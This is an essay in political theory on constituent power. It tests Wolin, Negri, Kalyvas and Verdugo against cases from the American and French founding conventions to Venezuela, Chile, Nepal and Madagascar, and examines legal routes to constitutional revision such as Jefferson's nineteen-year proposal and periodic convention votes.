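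For Wolin, unlike Schmitt, a people forms only when strangers act together. Yang thinks this leaves out everyone who stays at home or likes things as they are. Those who act might then treat the rest as enemies and claim to be the only true voice of the public.

Wolin tried to avoid this result by supporting many small movements, each with its own concerns, but Yang thinks this creates a dilemma. People who set out to defeat the state must become as centralised and violent as it is, and they will probably lose because the state controls the army. If they change daily life in their schools, churches and workplaces instead, it is unclear what they are constituting. Yang concludes that Wolin either abandons constituent power or prepares the way for a populist version of Schmitt's sovereign.

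The charge of populism is the weaker half of this conclusion. Yang infers it largely from what Wolin left unsaid, and hundreds of local groups without a common leader would give a would-be sovereign little to take over. The other half is harder to answer, because although parents who improve a school do something worthwhile, calling it constituent power would stretch the term as far as Negri did.

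### Cane on what lasts between episodes

Cane gives more weight to the local side of Wolin's thought. In the 1980s Wolin defended an American tradition of local self-government that he traced to the seventeenth century, and he feared that liberal individualism and large organisations were destroying it. But this tradition excluded many people, and Cane thinks Wolin turned to fugitive democracy in the 1990s partly to deal with that problem. A sudden revolt can break up inequalities that local custom protects, but it cannot give people the experience they gain from years of running local affairs.

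In Cane's view, Wolin kept both but never fully reconciled them. Around 2000 he also came to value constitutional limits and representative institutions, because he thought Americans were losing them. Cane calls the combination of all three "polymorphous" democracy. David McIvor, whose argument KPFA's *Democratic Practice Against “Superpower”* summarises, likewise thinks that Wolin wanted enduring democratic ways of thinking and acting.

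If Cane is right, people exercise popular power in episodes, but their capacity for it can grow or decay in the years between, depending on what they do. This reading makes Wolin less vulnerable to Yang's charge that he rejected everything established. But it is hard to reconcile with the starker claims of *Norm and Form*, where constitution and revolution destroy each other.

### Leaving room for democracy to return

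If Wolin is right that no institution can sustain democracy, the drafters of a constitution cannot secure it by designing a better parliament. The most they can do is leave room for it to return. Some of what this requires is fairly clear. Local bodies need enough power for people to learn something by running them, and choosing officials by lot and rotating them can stop them from becoming a permanent class. Basnett would add changes to the laws on unions and strikes. People also have to be able to meet, and to keep a record of earlier struggles, without permission from the officials they may want to challenge.

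However, officials still decide how much room for popular action is enough. At the 2004 Democratic convention in Boston, the authorities provided protesters with a space enclosed by fences and netting. Wolin's complaint about constitutions also applies here, because the authorities decided in advance how much popular action to allow.

A political order that leaves room for democratic episodes must therefore sometimes be lenient with people who break its rules. The federal government did not prosecute the Love Canal residents who had detained its officials. But San Francisco's vigilantes also escaped punishment, and Wolin gives no rule for telling the two cases apart. The residents, unlike the vigilantes, killed nobody. A lenient government could reasonably refuse leniency to people who kill, although Wolin did not set that limit.

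## What happened when movements tried to keep a founding open

Wolin thought officials always end up deciding how much popular action to allow. Several movements have tried to prevent this by giving the people a lasting part in the constitution, and their histories provide a rough test of the theories. In the four best-known attempts and three recent ones, people got far enough to write a new constitution or at least win a promise of one. Most attempts probably fail earlier, so these cases show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

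### The American conventions, 1776–1789

As royal government collapsed in the American colonies, conventions with no standing in colonial law wrote new constitutions. Kalyvas considers them the first bodies to give constituent power a political form. Massachusetts took the most care to separate constitution-writing from ordinary lawmaking. In 1778 its legislature drafted a constitution and sent it to the towns, which rejected it by about five to one. Concord had already objected that a legislature able to make a constitution could also change it, so citizens would have no protection against the legislature. In 1779 voters elected a convention solely to write a constitution, and the towns debated its draft clause by clause before approving it in 1780.

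Pennsylvania tried to keep its founding open through scheduled reviews. Under its 1776 constitution, voters elected a Council of Censors every seven years to look for breaches of the constitution and, if two-thirds of the members agreed, to call a convention. The first Council met in 1783, split into two parties and never reached two-thirds. Madison cited its quarrels in *Federalist* No. 50 as evidence against scheduled reviews. In 1789 the state assembly called a convention itself, which the constitution gave it no power to do, and the constitution of 1790 abolished the Censors.

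The federal founding also broke the existing rules. The Articles of Confederation, in force since 1781, allowed changes only if Congress and all thirteen state legislatures agreed. In February 1787 Congress endorsed a convention in Philadelphia for the "sole and express purpose" of revising them. The fifty-five delegates, most of them chosen by state legislatures, met in secret and wrote a replacement that would take effect once conventions in nine states had ratified it. Rhode Island sent nobody, and its voters later rejected the document by more than ten to one, though many supporters boycotted the vote. The new government began work in 1789, before North Carolina and Rhode Island had ratified. Madison defended dropping the unanimity rule on the grounds that it would have let one state decide for the other twelve.

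Popular pressure continued after ratification. Several state conventions demanded amendments, and Virginia and New York asked Congress to call a second federal convention. Madison, who dreaded one, steered a list of amendments through the first Congress. Ten of them became the Bill of Rights in 1791, and no second federal convention has met since.

Locke's theory fits this history badly, because the old Congress, though weak and short of money, had not dissolved and itself passed the draft on to the states. State legislatures called the ratifying conventions, so this was also not the multitude acting against institutions that Negri's theory would suggest. Verdugo emphasises that a small elite of white slave-owning men wrote the text behind closed doors. He also cites the historian Michael Klarman, who thinks the outcome was unlikely, though this is easy to forget now that Americans revere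 the document.

### The French constitution of 1793

French voters elected the National Convention in 1792, after the fall of the monarchy, to write a republican constitution. Condorcet's draft had no chance of adoption after 2 June 1793, when an armed crowd forced the Convention to expel his allies. A committee that included Louis Saint-Just, a close associate of Robespierre, then wrote a new one in about eight days. In the popular vote that followed, nearly 1.8 million men approved it and fewer than 20,000 voted against, although most eligible voters stayed away.

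On paper, this constitution gave the people a more active role than any before it. Local assemblies of 200 to 600 citizens would elect deputies and could object to proposed laws. Citizens could demand a constitutional revision, and the accompanying declaration of rights made insurrection a duty when the government violated the people's rights.

None of this took effect. The Convention was supposed to dissolve itself and make way for an elected legislature. But France was at war with most of its neighbours, and several of its largest cities were in revolt. On 10 October 1793 the Convention declared that the government would remain "revolutionary" until peace came, and the Terror followed. The emergency was real, but the deputies who judged its seriousness also stayed in office because of it. Nobody could lawfully overrule them, because the Convention had suspended the constitution that would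 have given the local assemblies their new powers.

After Robespierre fell in 1794, the Convention abolished price controls and bread ran short. Christodoulidis (2023) recounts in *The undiminished constituent* that Parisians rose in May 1795 with the slogan "Bread and the 1793 constitution". The Convention put the rising down by force. It also had a decree against seditious gatherings, which had been proposed by Sieyès, a leading theorist of constituent power. It then wrote a more conservative constitution, which voters approved as they had the 1793 one.

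The written right of insurrection did not protect the people who rose in 1795, since a government willing to suspend a constitution will also suspend the right to defend it. The constitution inspired people for longer, and the revolutionaries of 1848 drew on it. This fits Wolin's view that democracy can return while people remember it. It supports Negri less, because for half a century mostly the memory survived.

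### The soviets, 1917–1921

In February 1917, by the old Russian calendar, workers and soldiers in Petrograd elected delegates to a council, or soviet, as strikers had done in 1905. Voters could recall their delegate at any time. Politicians from the old parliament formed a Provisional Government, but the Soviet told soldiers to obey the government only when its orders did not conflict with the Soviet's. For eight months neither body could govern without the other, while soviets spread to hundreds of towns.

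In October the Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government in the soviets' name. Russians then elected a Constituent Assembly, in which the Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote. The Assembly, like the soviets, had a claim to speak for the people. It met on 5 January 1918 and refused to endorse the new government. Armed guards closed the session the next morning, and the Bolsheviks dissolved the Assembly on the ground that the soviets were a higher form of democracy.

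The soviets lost their independence soon afterwards. In the spring of 1918 rival socialist parties won elections to soviets in several provincial towns, and the Bolsheviks annulled results or closed the soviets. In June they expelled most of their rivals from the national executive. The constitution of July 1918 gave town voters far more weight than peasants and took the vote from employers, traders and clergy. When sailors at the Kronstadt naval base demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot in March 1921, the Red Army stormed the fortress. The soviets continued to meet for another seventy years, mostly to approve the party's decisions.

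According to *Continuous crisis*, Negri traced the soviets' decline to state planning and thought that Western governments had learned from the Soviet example. Under the New Deal, for instance, they recognised trade unions and accepted higher wages in return for rising output. But the party was overruling elections in Russia ten years before the first five-year plan, which suggests a simpler cause of the soviets' decline. That political control came before planning is a problem for a theory that traces politics back to labour.

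In *How to Make the Moment Last?*, Plaetzer (2022) objects that the political theorist Massimiliano Tomba values communes and soviets mainly as ruptures, while the people who built them wanted them to last. Tomba treats these bodies as a third kind of institution, neither constituent nor constituted power, and argues that the 1918 Soviet constitution merely "formalized" what the councils were already doing. But by July 1918 the Bolsheviks had closed soviets that voted against them, so the constitution also formalized that suppression. Plaetzer's objection applies to Wolin as well, since the Kronstadt sailors were asking for regular elections, a very ordinary institution.

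### Venezuela, 1999–2017

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer, won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998 after promising a constituent assembly, which the 1961 constitution did not provide for. In January 1999 the Supreme Court allowed a referendum on whether to convene one. Verdugo counts Venezuela among the countries where judges appealed to constituent power to allow an assembly that was initially illegal. Nearly 90 percent of those who voted said yes, but turnout was below 40 percent. Chávez's allies then won more than 90 percent of the assembly's seats with about two-thirds of the vote.

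The assembly claimed unlimited authority. Before writing any of the constitution, it gave itself power over the judiciary and curtailed the powers of the elected Congress. The president of the Supreme Court resigned, saying that the court had committed suicide to avoid being assassinated. In December 1999, 72 per cent of those voting approved the new constitution.

Verdugo cites the political scientist Dario Azzellini for evidence that Chávez knew Negri's book on constituent power and used its ideas in his speeches. No other government has come as close as Chávez's to putting Negri's theory into practice. But Chávez's use of the theory does not show that it caused the assembly. The judges who let him hold his referendum relied on the jurists' doctrine of constituent power, which Negri had criticised, and Chávez would probably have asked for a referendum whatever he had been reading.

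Azzellini's *Constituent Power in Motion* describes a "two-track approach" in Venezuela that combined action from below with action from above. Radical Ecological Democracy's *The Communal State in Venezuela* sets out the ideal behind it, in which organised citizens are the main agents of change and the state supports them. From 2006 the main bodies for this were communal councils, in which neighbours chose and ran local projects. The councils gave many poor people their first experience of managing public money. But they had to register with the government, and most of their money came from the state's oil revenue, so a neighbourhood that needed a water pipe had good reason to avoid conflict with the president.

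Voters could still refuse Chávez, and in 2007 they narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, gave them fewer chances. The opposition won the National Assembly in December 2015, and the following year the electoral authority halted a petition for a referendum on removing Maduro. In May 2017, during protests in which more than a hundred people died, Maduro called a new constituent assembly without first asking voters whether they wanted one, as Chávez had done. The Supreme Court ruled that the constitution's article on calling an assembly did not require such a vote.

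The rules for electing this assembly favoured small municipalities and reserved about a third of the seats for groups such as workers, students and pensioners. The opposition boycotted the vote. The government announced that more than eight million people had voted, but the company that supplied the voting machines said the true figure was at least a million lower. The assembly dismissed the attorney general, who had criticised Maduro, and took over the powers of the elected legislature. It closed at the end of 2020 without producing a constitution.

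Andrew Arato, in a 2017 essay for Public Seminar, explains why populist governments seek new constitutions. Courts and legislatures limit a leader who claims to embody the people, and a new constitution lets him weaken them while appearing more democratic than his critics. Arato thinks this works best early, while the leader is popular, as Chávez was, and that Maduro may have waited too long. Jean Cohen's warning that some leader would eventually declare himself the constituent power describes 2017 well. Negri could fairly answer that a president's decree is the opposite of what he meant, but his theory gave Venezuelans no way to stop a president from using its language, and the state still controlled the army and the oil.

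### Chile, 2019–2023

A rise in Santiago's metro fares set off protests in October 2019 that soon turned against the constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. On 15 November, party leaders agreed to let voters decide whether to replace it. Congress then amended the constitution to create a procedure for replacing it. Voters elected a Convention of 155 members, with equal representation of men and women and seventeen seats for Indigenous peoples. After voters rejected the Convention's draft, the parties arranged a second attempt, in which experts appointed by Congress prepared a text and an elected council revised it. The right had done badly in the Convention election but dominated the council.

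| National vote | Question | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2020 | Should Chile write a new constitution? | 78% yes | 51%, voluntary |
| 4 September 2022 | Approve the Convention's draft? | 62% no | 86%, compulsory |
| 17 December 2023 | Approve the council's draft? | 56% no | about 85%, compulsory |

The old constitution, much amended since Pinochet, stayed in force. In December 2025 Chileans elected as president José Antonio Kast, whose party had led the second drafting council. His victory made another attempt from the left unlikely for some years.

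The protests led Congress in August 2022 to lower the majority it needs for constitutional amendments to four-sevenths, which made the text easier to change than at any time since the dictatorship. By Kalyvas's participation test, the Convention was one of the best founding bodies on record. Its failure shows that a body can include many kinds of people and still misjudge what most people want. Compulsory voting probably contributed to the failure too, since about five million more people voted in 2022 than in 2020.

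Some members of the Convention had claimed that its authority went beyond drafting. Verdugo reports that the first article of its rules of procedure declared that the Convention held original constituent power, and that some politicians wanted to lower the two-thirds majority the parties had agreed on for approving its text. Neither effort changed the outcome, because the Convention kept the two-thirds rule and voters made the final decision on the draft. The 7.9 million votes against the draft are hard to reconcile with the view that the Convention was the people.

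### Nepal from September 2025

On 8 September 2025 young Nepalis marched against corruption and a government ban on social media, and police shot nineteen people dead. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army restored order and asked young organisers whom they wanted as interim leader. They put the question to the more than 100,000 members of a server on Discord, a chat platform. The members chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, and the president appointed her on 12 September.

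Her appointment strained the 2015 constitution, which requires the prime minister to be a member of the lower house and bars former chief justices from most other public offices. The president relied instead on his general duty to protect the constitution. Locke's theory applies only in part, because the government had fallen but the presidency, the army and the constitution remained. The organisers worked with what was left and did not try to replace it.

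The Discord poll could not meet Kalyvas's test. Fewer than 8,000 people reportedly took part in the final round, in a country of about 30 million, and nobody could check who they were or whether they were in Nepal, so the poll worked better as a proposal than as a decision. Karki's main task was to hold an election within six months, giving the rest of the country a vote. After that election, in March 2026, Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister at the head of the young Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP).

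ConstitutionNet's *Constitution Amendment or Constitutional Rewriting?* notes that the protesters did not originally seek a new constitution. The idea entered the discussion later, through a ten-point agreement between their representatives and the government that called for constitutional reform and a place for young people in it. Shah's government formed a task force under his political adviser. The task force consulted 184 experts and collected more than 44,000 suggestions online, according to the Nepali daily *Kantipur*. The RSP's plans include a directly elected head of government, and Nepali Times' *Making amends* concluded from these plans that the party wanted a fundamental overhaul.

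In early July the major parties walked out of the task force in a dispute over whether it was preparing amendments or a new constitution (The Kathmandu Post, *Major parties walk out of constitution review taskforce*, 2026). The task force's paper ran to 500 pages. *Kantipur* counted changes to 245 of the constitution's 308 articles, and constitutional lawyers told the newspaper that this amounted to rewriting the constitution. Colón-Ríos would probably agree, since he judges a refounding by how much changes. In late September the parties still could not agree on how much to amend, The Kathmandu Post reported.

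The initiative had moved from the streets to the prime minister's office within a year, as Wolin would have expected. But the protests also brought down a government and led to an election that a new party won, so popular power did not disappear when the crowds went home.

### Madagascar from October 2025

Madagascar's protests began in late September 2025 over cuts to water and electricity. On 11 October an army unit called CAPSAT refused to fire on the crowds and joined them. The same unit had helped the president, Andry Rajoelina, take power in 2009. Rajoelina fled, parliament voted to impeach him, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT announced that the army was taking charge. The High Constitutional Court invited Randrianirina to act as head of state, and he took office as "President of the Refoundation". The constitution requires an election within sixty days when the presidency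 becomes vacant, but he spoke of a transition of up to two years.

The promised refounding was to start with a national consultation, run by the council of Christian churches, and lead to elections in 2027. More than a year later the consultation had not really begun, Radio France Internationale reported in allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). The churches expected to publish its conclusions only after May 2027, although the government's timetable put the first vote between May and July, allAfrica had reported in August. Young people did have their own consultation in the summer. When participants quarrelled over whether Madagascar should become a federation, the colonel said voters should decide, according to allAfrica's *Forme de l'État malgache* (2026).

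In November 2026 a two-day meeting on Madagascar's elections voted by show of hands to hold a constitutional referendum first. *Le référendum constitutionnel recueille une large adhésion* (Mandimbisoa R., 2026) cites a reported 95 per cent in favour and notes that nobody had yet settled what the constitution would say. The meeting also proposed rules for the referendum, which Mandimbisoa R. described the next day. Neighbourhood assemblies might choose the polling staff, which would give residents some control over the count. But civil society organisations would not be allowed to campaign, supposedly to protect their neutrality, and campaign spending would be unlimited. A week later The Rio Times' *Madagascar May Hold Only One Vote in 2027* (2026) reported that the government now treated the referendum as its main vote of 2027, and that a presidential election that year looked harder to hold.

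Locke would have approved of the soldiers who refused to shoot, but he offers little guidance to people whose rescuers then stay in office. The protesters could bring down a president only after part of the army changed sides, and the army has held the strongest position since. Hobbes thought that a people who can meet only when their ruler calls them have lost their power. That may prove too pessimistic in this case, because voters can reject a draft constitution, as Chileans did twice. Voters here would find it easier to do so if the groups best placed to organise a "no" vote were free to campaign.

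### Verdugo's dilemma and the defenders' reply

Verdugo doubts that a united people has ever written a constitution, and argues that the theory of constituent power misdescribes how countries make them. He says the work is done by inexperienced politicians who bargain against a deadline while thinking about the next election. He builds on a paradox that the political theorist Jon Elster described in 1995. Drafters ought to write a constitution in calm conditions, because it is meant to last, but the public rarely wants a new one except in a crisis. The seven cases mostly support Verdugo's argument. Even the Massachusetts convention, the most orderly of these bodies, met during a war.

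He also thinks the theory makes a crisis worse. Ecuador's constituent assembly of 2007 ordered the dissolution of Congress, and some citizens asked the Constitutional Court to rule that the assembly had only limited powers. The court answered that constituent power was unlimited. Both sides had accepted the theory, so they could argue only about whether the assembly had total power or very little, and nobody looked for a compromise.

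This creates a dilemma for those who want to rescue the theory by adding democratic conditions. If elections and parties are not working, an assembly cannot credibly speak for the people, and a leader may claim to do so in its place. If they are working reasonably well, a radical break is unnecessary because the country can reform its constitution through existing institutions. Verdugo's preferred example is Ireland, where assemblies wholly or partly of randomly chosen citizens discussed questions set by politicians. Voters later approved same-sex marriage and ended the constitutional ban on abortion. In *Constitutionalizing conflict*, Bell supports him by drawing on experience with peace settlements. She would ask whether a change replaces the underlying political settlement, and whether the new one is more democratic and pluralist.

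Gary Jacobsohn and Yaniv Roznai, whom Verdugo quotes, reply with the example of South Africa, which moved from apartheid to its present constitution in stages that preserved much legal continuity. They think the constitution still owed its legitimacy to the people's constituent power. Verdugo asks what the concept adds to an account of the negotiations. It arguably explains why the negotiators left the final constitution to an assembly that all South Africans could elect, instead of keeping the interim one they had written in 1993.

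*Constituent Power and the Law* (Colón-Ríos 2021) separates constituent power from sovereignty, so a constituent assembly may write a constitution without also gaining the right to make ordinary laws, dismiss officials or close the courts. This distinction answers much of the objection from Ecuador, and under it most of what Maduro's assembly did would have exceeded its authority. But someone must be able to enforce the distinction, and in Venezuela the judges sided with Maduro.

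Christodoulidis defends the concept more boldly. He thinks people need the idea of constituent power to judge whether their institutions still let them govern themselves, though he does not want permanent revolution. He also asks who bears the "transaction costs" that Verdugo wants to reduce. He argues that Chile's constitution had blocked the ordinary routes to change, and that constituent power appeared in the rules that created the Convention, because nobody had the authority to create such a body. In his view, the project still has "unspent claims on the future" despite the 2022 defeat.

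His legal point is doubtful, because Congress created the Convention by amending the constitution under its existing rules. But his political point seems right, since Congress had left those rules alone for years and acted only when more than a million people were in the streets. The Chilean case also shows a gap in the dilemma, because a country can have fair elections and competent courts while its constitution prevents voters from deciding some questions. Ordinary reform is then available in theory, but it may still take a revolt to start it.

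Scholars on both sides may also look mainly at processes that somebody in government supported. Hughes (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Constituent Power*, finds this bias towards state actors in theories of recent Latin American constitutions, and argues that attempts without the state's support expose it. Verdugo's advice to work through existing institutions has the same limit, since in Madagascar the existing institution was a constitutional court that handed power to a colonel.

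The advice suits Nepal better, since the country has held a competitive election and its parliament can amend almost any article with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Ojaswee Bhattarai, writing for ConstitutionNet, wants Nepal to begin by finding out which parts of the 2015 constitution have worked. Verdugo could reasonably ask why the task force proposed changing four-fifths of the articles without doing this first.

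## Legal routes to refounding and how often they have worked

Verdugo's advice to work through existing institutions is easiest to follow where the constitution itself gives citizens a way to replace it. Jefferson wanted much more, and wrote to James Madison from Paris on 6 September 1789 that every constitution should expire after a fixed term, which he calculated.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

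Jefferson thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it produces without owning it. In his view, a dead man has no rights over his land, and his heirs or creditors receive it only because their society's laws give it to them. He argued that no such law connects one generation to the next. They are like two independent nations, so the first cannot make the second pay its debts or obey its constitution.

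The historian Sloan (1993) notes in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that much of this was commonplace at the time. Jefferson's arithmetic was more unusual. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. Since real people are born and die at different times, he then asked how long it takes for half the adults alive at the time of an agreement to die.

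Jefferson used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. Suppose that 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. The society then always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are adults over 21, and the number of people at each age never changes. After ten years, today's surviving adults will all be over 31, and there will be as many of them as there are people over 31 now. Half of today's adults will therefore be dead once the youngest survivors reach the median adult age, which is 39 years and 8 months. That takes 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years.

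Jefferson applied the 19-year figure first to public debts and then to constitutions and laws. Enforcing a constitution or law for longer than that, he wrote, would be "an act of force and not of right". The figure depends on how long people live, and the same calculation gives roughly thirty years with the death rates of a rich country today.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that people who can repeal a law are as free as if it had lapsed. He replied that repeal is harder than it looks, because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct it. Automatic lapse means that a law's supporters have to find a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents having to find one to repeal it. But if a constitution lapsed, the same factions could also prevent agreement on a new one and leave the country with none. Madison, replying in February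 1790, added that people can consent to a constitution tacitly, by living under it without objecting.

In an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval, a Virginian who wanted to reform the state's constitution, Jefferson scaled back his earlier proposal and suggested that a constitution should provide for its own revision every nineteen or twenty years. The old constitution would stay in force until people agreed on a change.

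### Condorcet's conventions and the clauses of 1793

Condorcet chose almost the same interval. His draft constitution of February 1793 required the French legislature to call a convention in the twentieth year and allowed citizens to demand one sooner.

The plan relied on primary assemblies, local meetings of between 450 and 900 citizens. Anyone who objected to a law, or wanted a new one, needed fifty signatures to make his assembly discuss the matter. If a majority there agreed, the question went to the other assemblies in the commune and then to the whole department. If a majority in the department agreed, the legislature had to consider the proposal. If the legislature refused it and a second department took up the complaint, every primary assembly in France would vote. A legislature that lost this vote had to face new elections.

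Under Condorcet's plan, a single citizen could start a process that ended in a national vote, but he had to persuade a larger group at each step. Condorcet hoped this would replace riots, which he thought happened because people had no regular way to make themselves heard. The plan also required a lot of people's time, because every proposal that succeeded locally meant more meetings for everyone else, and most French voters of the 1790s did not attend even the important ones.

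The constitution that the Convention adopted in June 1793 kept the assemblies but dropped the automatic convention. Article 28 of its declaration of rights stated, as Jefferson did, that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. Under article 115, if a tenth of the primary assemblies in each of more than half the departments requested a convention, the legislature had to ask all the primary assemblies whether they wanted one. Little more than 5 per cent of the assemblies in France could therefore have been enough to force the vote.

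Article 116 gave a convention the powers of the legislature as well as the task of revision, and article 117 limited its constitutional changes to the matters for which the voters had called it. Colón-Ríos's rule is nearly the opposite, since it lets an assembly rewrite the whole constitution but not pass ordinary laws.

### Who can start, block and ratify

Some modern constitutions follow Condorcet's draft and require a vote at fixed intervals on whether to hold a convention, while others, like the text of 1793, require one only on request. Ballotpedia's *Fourteen states require periodic votes on a constitutional convention question* lists the American states with fixed intervals. Five hold the vote every ten years, Michigan every sixteen, and eight every twenty.

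| Route | Who can start it | Signatures needed | Who can block it | Who ratifies the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, total revision | Citizens or parliament | 100,000 within 18 months | Voters, in a first vote on whether to begin, if citizens start it or the two chambers disagree | A majority of voters and of cantons |
| Periodic question, 14 US states | Nobody needs to, because the question returns on schedule | None | Voters, and in practice officials who fail to act | Voters |
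| Venezuela, articles 347–349 | President, two-thirds of the legislature, two-thirds of municipal councils, or citizens | 15% of registered voters | Existing institutions may not obstruct the assembly | Not stated |
| Bolivia, article 411 | President, a majority of the legislature, or citizens | 20% of the electorate | Voters, in a first vote | Voters, after two-thirds of the assembly |
| Ecuador, article 444 | President, two-thirds of the legislature, or citizens | 12% of registered voters | The Constitutional Court, which reviews the question, and voters, in a first vote | Voters |

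Collecting the required signatures takes much more work in some countries than in others. The Swiss need signatures from fewer than 2 per cent of their voters. Ecuador requires 12 per cent, or about 1.7 million people, and Venezuela requires 15 per cent, or more than three million. Bolivia requires 20 per cent, or about 1.5 million, for both partial and total reforms. In 2023 a group of Bolivian lawyers sought a partial reform to change how the country chooses judges, but they collected little more than half the signatures they needed.

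The constitutions of the three South American countries describe a constituent assembly as an act of the whole people, but they make it much easier for a president to request one than for citizens to do so. A president can begin the process by signing a decree. Citizens have not yet started an assembly by petition in any of the three countries.

In Switzerland, if citizens propose a total revision and voters agree, both chambers of parliament face new elections, and the new parliament then writes the text. This gives ordinary legislators the work that Sieyès reserved for extraordinary representatives. Citizens have forced a vote on total revision twice, in 1880 and 1935, and voters rejected the proposal both times. Parliament initiated the present constitution, which took effect in 2000 and mostly reorganised existing law. It won 59 per cent of the vote and a narrow majority of the cantons.

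### The case for weak constitutionalism

In *Weak Constitutionalism* (2012), Colón-Ríos gives the general argument for routes that citizens can start. He distinguishes democracy in daily government from democracy over the fundamental laws. Most modern constitutions provide the first, through elections and free speech, but make the fundamental laws almost impossible for citizens to change. He thinks even a constitution with a perfectly democratic origin has this defect, because those who live under it later have no comparable chance to decide.

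As a remedy, he proposes that every element of the constitution be open to change and that changes to the fundamentals involve more participation than ordinary lawmaking does. In practice, citizens who collect enough signatures could force a referendum on whether to elect a constituent assembly, and voters would then accept or reject the assembly's draft.

The word "weak" is slightly misleading, since it applies only to the constitution's limits on what citizens can change. Colón-Ríos would allow strict limits on what the legislature can change by itself. For instance, a parliament might have no power to abolish presidential elections, while a constituent assembly could do so with the voters' approval.

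An assembly could therefore also remove a right that a minority depends on, and Colón-Ríos, like Kalyvas, mainly protects people's ability to participate. But most existing constitutions also let a large enough majority repeal rights, so the difference is partly in how many obstacles that majority faces.

Another problem is that collecting a million signatures takes money, lawyers and volunteers. Camila Vergara, a Chilean political theorist, starts from inequalities in resources like these in *Systemic Corruption* (2020). She argues that representative governments tend to drift towards oligarchy even when nobody breaks the law, because wealthy people have more influence over parties, laws and the press. By corruption she means this gradual drift rather than bribery. She thinks elections cannot correct it because voters choose among members of the same elite.

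Vergara takes Condorcet's primary assemblies as a model for what she calls plebeian institutions, which are reserved for ordinary people who hold no share in government. A national network of local assemblies could propose and veto laws and periodically revise the constitution. A separate office would carry out the assemblies' decisions and could impeach corrupt representatives.

Unlike a petition, local assemblies would give people somewhere to meet already. By Hobbes's test, the people would remain sovereign even between meetings, because they could assemble without their rulers' permission. But people with free time and strong opinions tend to dominate open meetings. A government that pays for local bodies can also make them dependent on it, as happened to Venezuela's communal councils. Vergara could guard against this dependence by giving the assemblies a fixed share of taxes, although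 an official would still have to transfer the money.

### Fifty years of votes in the American states

The American states held nearly 250 constitutional conventions between the 1770s and the 1970s, but very few since. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History* counts eleven states that revised their constitutions between 1948 and 1975 and only two since, Georgia in 1983 and Rhode Island in 1986.

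Rhode Island held the last convention to come from a periodic ballot question. Voters approved the convention in 1984, and according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral*, it proposed fourteen amendments in 1986, of which voters accepted eight. States have asked the question nearly forty times since 1984, by a rough count, and no convention has followed.

Most of the recent votes on whether to call a convention were lopsided. In 2017, 83 per cent of New York voters opposed one, as did about 70 per cent of Iowa voters in 2020. Voters in Alaska, Missouri and New Hampshire all refused in 2022 by about two to one or more. Rhode Islanders rejected a second convention in 2024 by 287,906 votes to 173,459, according to the state's official results in *2024 General Election* (2024).

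On 3 November 2026, Michigan voted on whether to call a constitutional convention. The Associated Press declared the proposal defeated that evening, with 15 per cent of votes counted and 75.5 per cent of those against (Dailey, 2026, *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*). That early figure resembles the 1978 result, when 23.3 per cent voted yes (Lupher, *Should Michigan Voters Call a Constitutional Convention in 2026?*). The question will next be on the ballot in 2042.

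A few of the failures had less to do with what voters wanted than with how votes were counted. Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1926)* explains that until 1960 a convention in Michigan needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so leaving the question blank was in effect a no vote. In 1948 and 1958 more people voted yes than no, but the proposal still failed. The state changed the rule in 1960, and the next year voters narrowly approved a convention, which drafted the present constitution. Maryland still had a similar rule in 2010, when the proposal for a convention failed even though 54 per cent of those who answered the question voted yes.

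Officials have also ignored or delayed conventions that voters approved. Iowans approved one in the early 1920s, but the legislature refused to arrange it, according to the State Constitutional Convention Clearinghouse's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*. New Yorkers approved one in 1886 by a huge majority, but it did not meet until 1894 because politicians quarrelled over how to choose the delegates. The delegates then wrote the dates and election rules for future conventions into the constitution, so that no later legislature could delay one in this way.

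Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote on whether to call a constitutional convention at least once every twenty years, but the last such vote was in 1970. According to Ballotpedia, Oklahoma, unlike the other thirteen states with this kind of requirement, gives nobody a clear duty to put the question on the ballot if the legislature does nothing. Jefferson's complaint that the people "cannot assemble themselves" therefore still applies there. In August 2026 Governor Kevin Stitt ordered a vote for April 2027, arguing that inaction could not cancel the requirement. The attorney general answered that only the legislature could start the process, and a former state lawmaker sued the governor in September (Ramos 2026, *Former state lawmaker sues Stitt over call for Oklahoma constitutional convention*).

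### Iceland's unused draft

Iceland came closer to a new constitution than any of these states but did not get one either. After its banks collapsed in 2008, parliament arranged for a forum of about 950 people, most of them chosen at random, to discuss what a constitution should contain. In November 2010 voters elected 25 citizens, from more than 500 candidates, to draft one. The Supreme Court annulled the election because of flaws in how officials had run it, so parliament appointed the winners to a council instead. They finished in four months and published drafts online for comment as they worked.

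In Iceland's advisory referendum of October 2012, two-thirds of those voting agreed that the draft should be the basis of a new constitution, on a turnout of 49 per cent. But under the existing constitution, parliament must pass a change twice, with an election in between. The sitting parliament never held a final vote on the draft. The parties that won the election of April 2013 had little interest in it, and Iceland has still not adopted it.

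Supporters of the draft had a good claim to speak for the people, and its opponents could point out that about half the electorate had not voted. The outcome depended instead on sitting legislators, who had the power to pass the draft. Some of them would have lost influence under it, because it proposed to give every vote equal weight, which would have reduced the advantage of rural districts.

### How long constitutions last

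Even so, countries often replace their constitutions. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and estimated that half end within nineteen years. The match with Jefferson's number is a coincidence, because constitutions did not end when the generation that made them did. Some lasted a few months, and a few have lasted more than a century.

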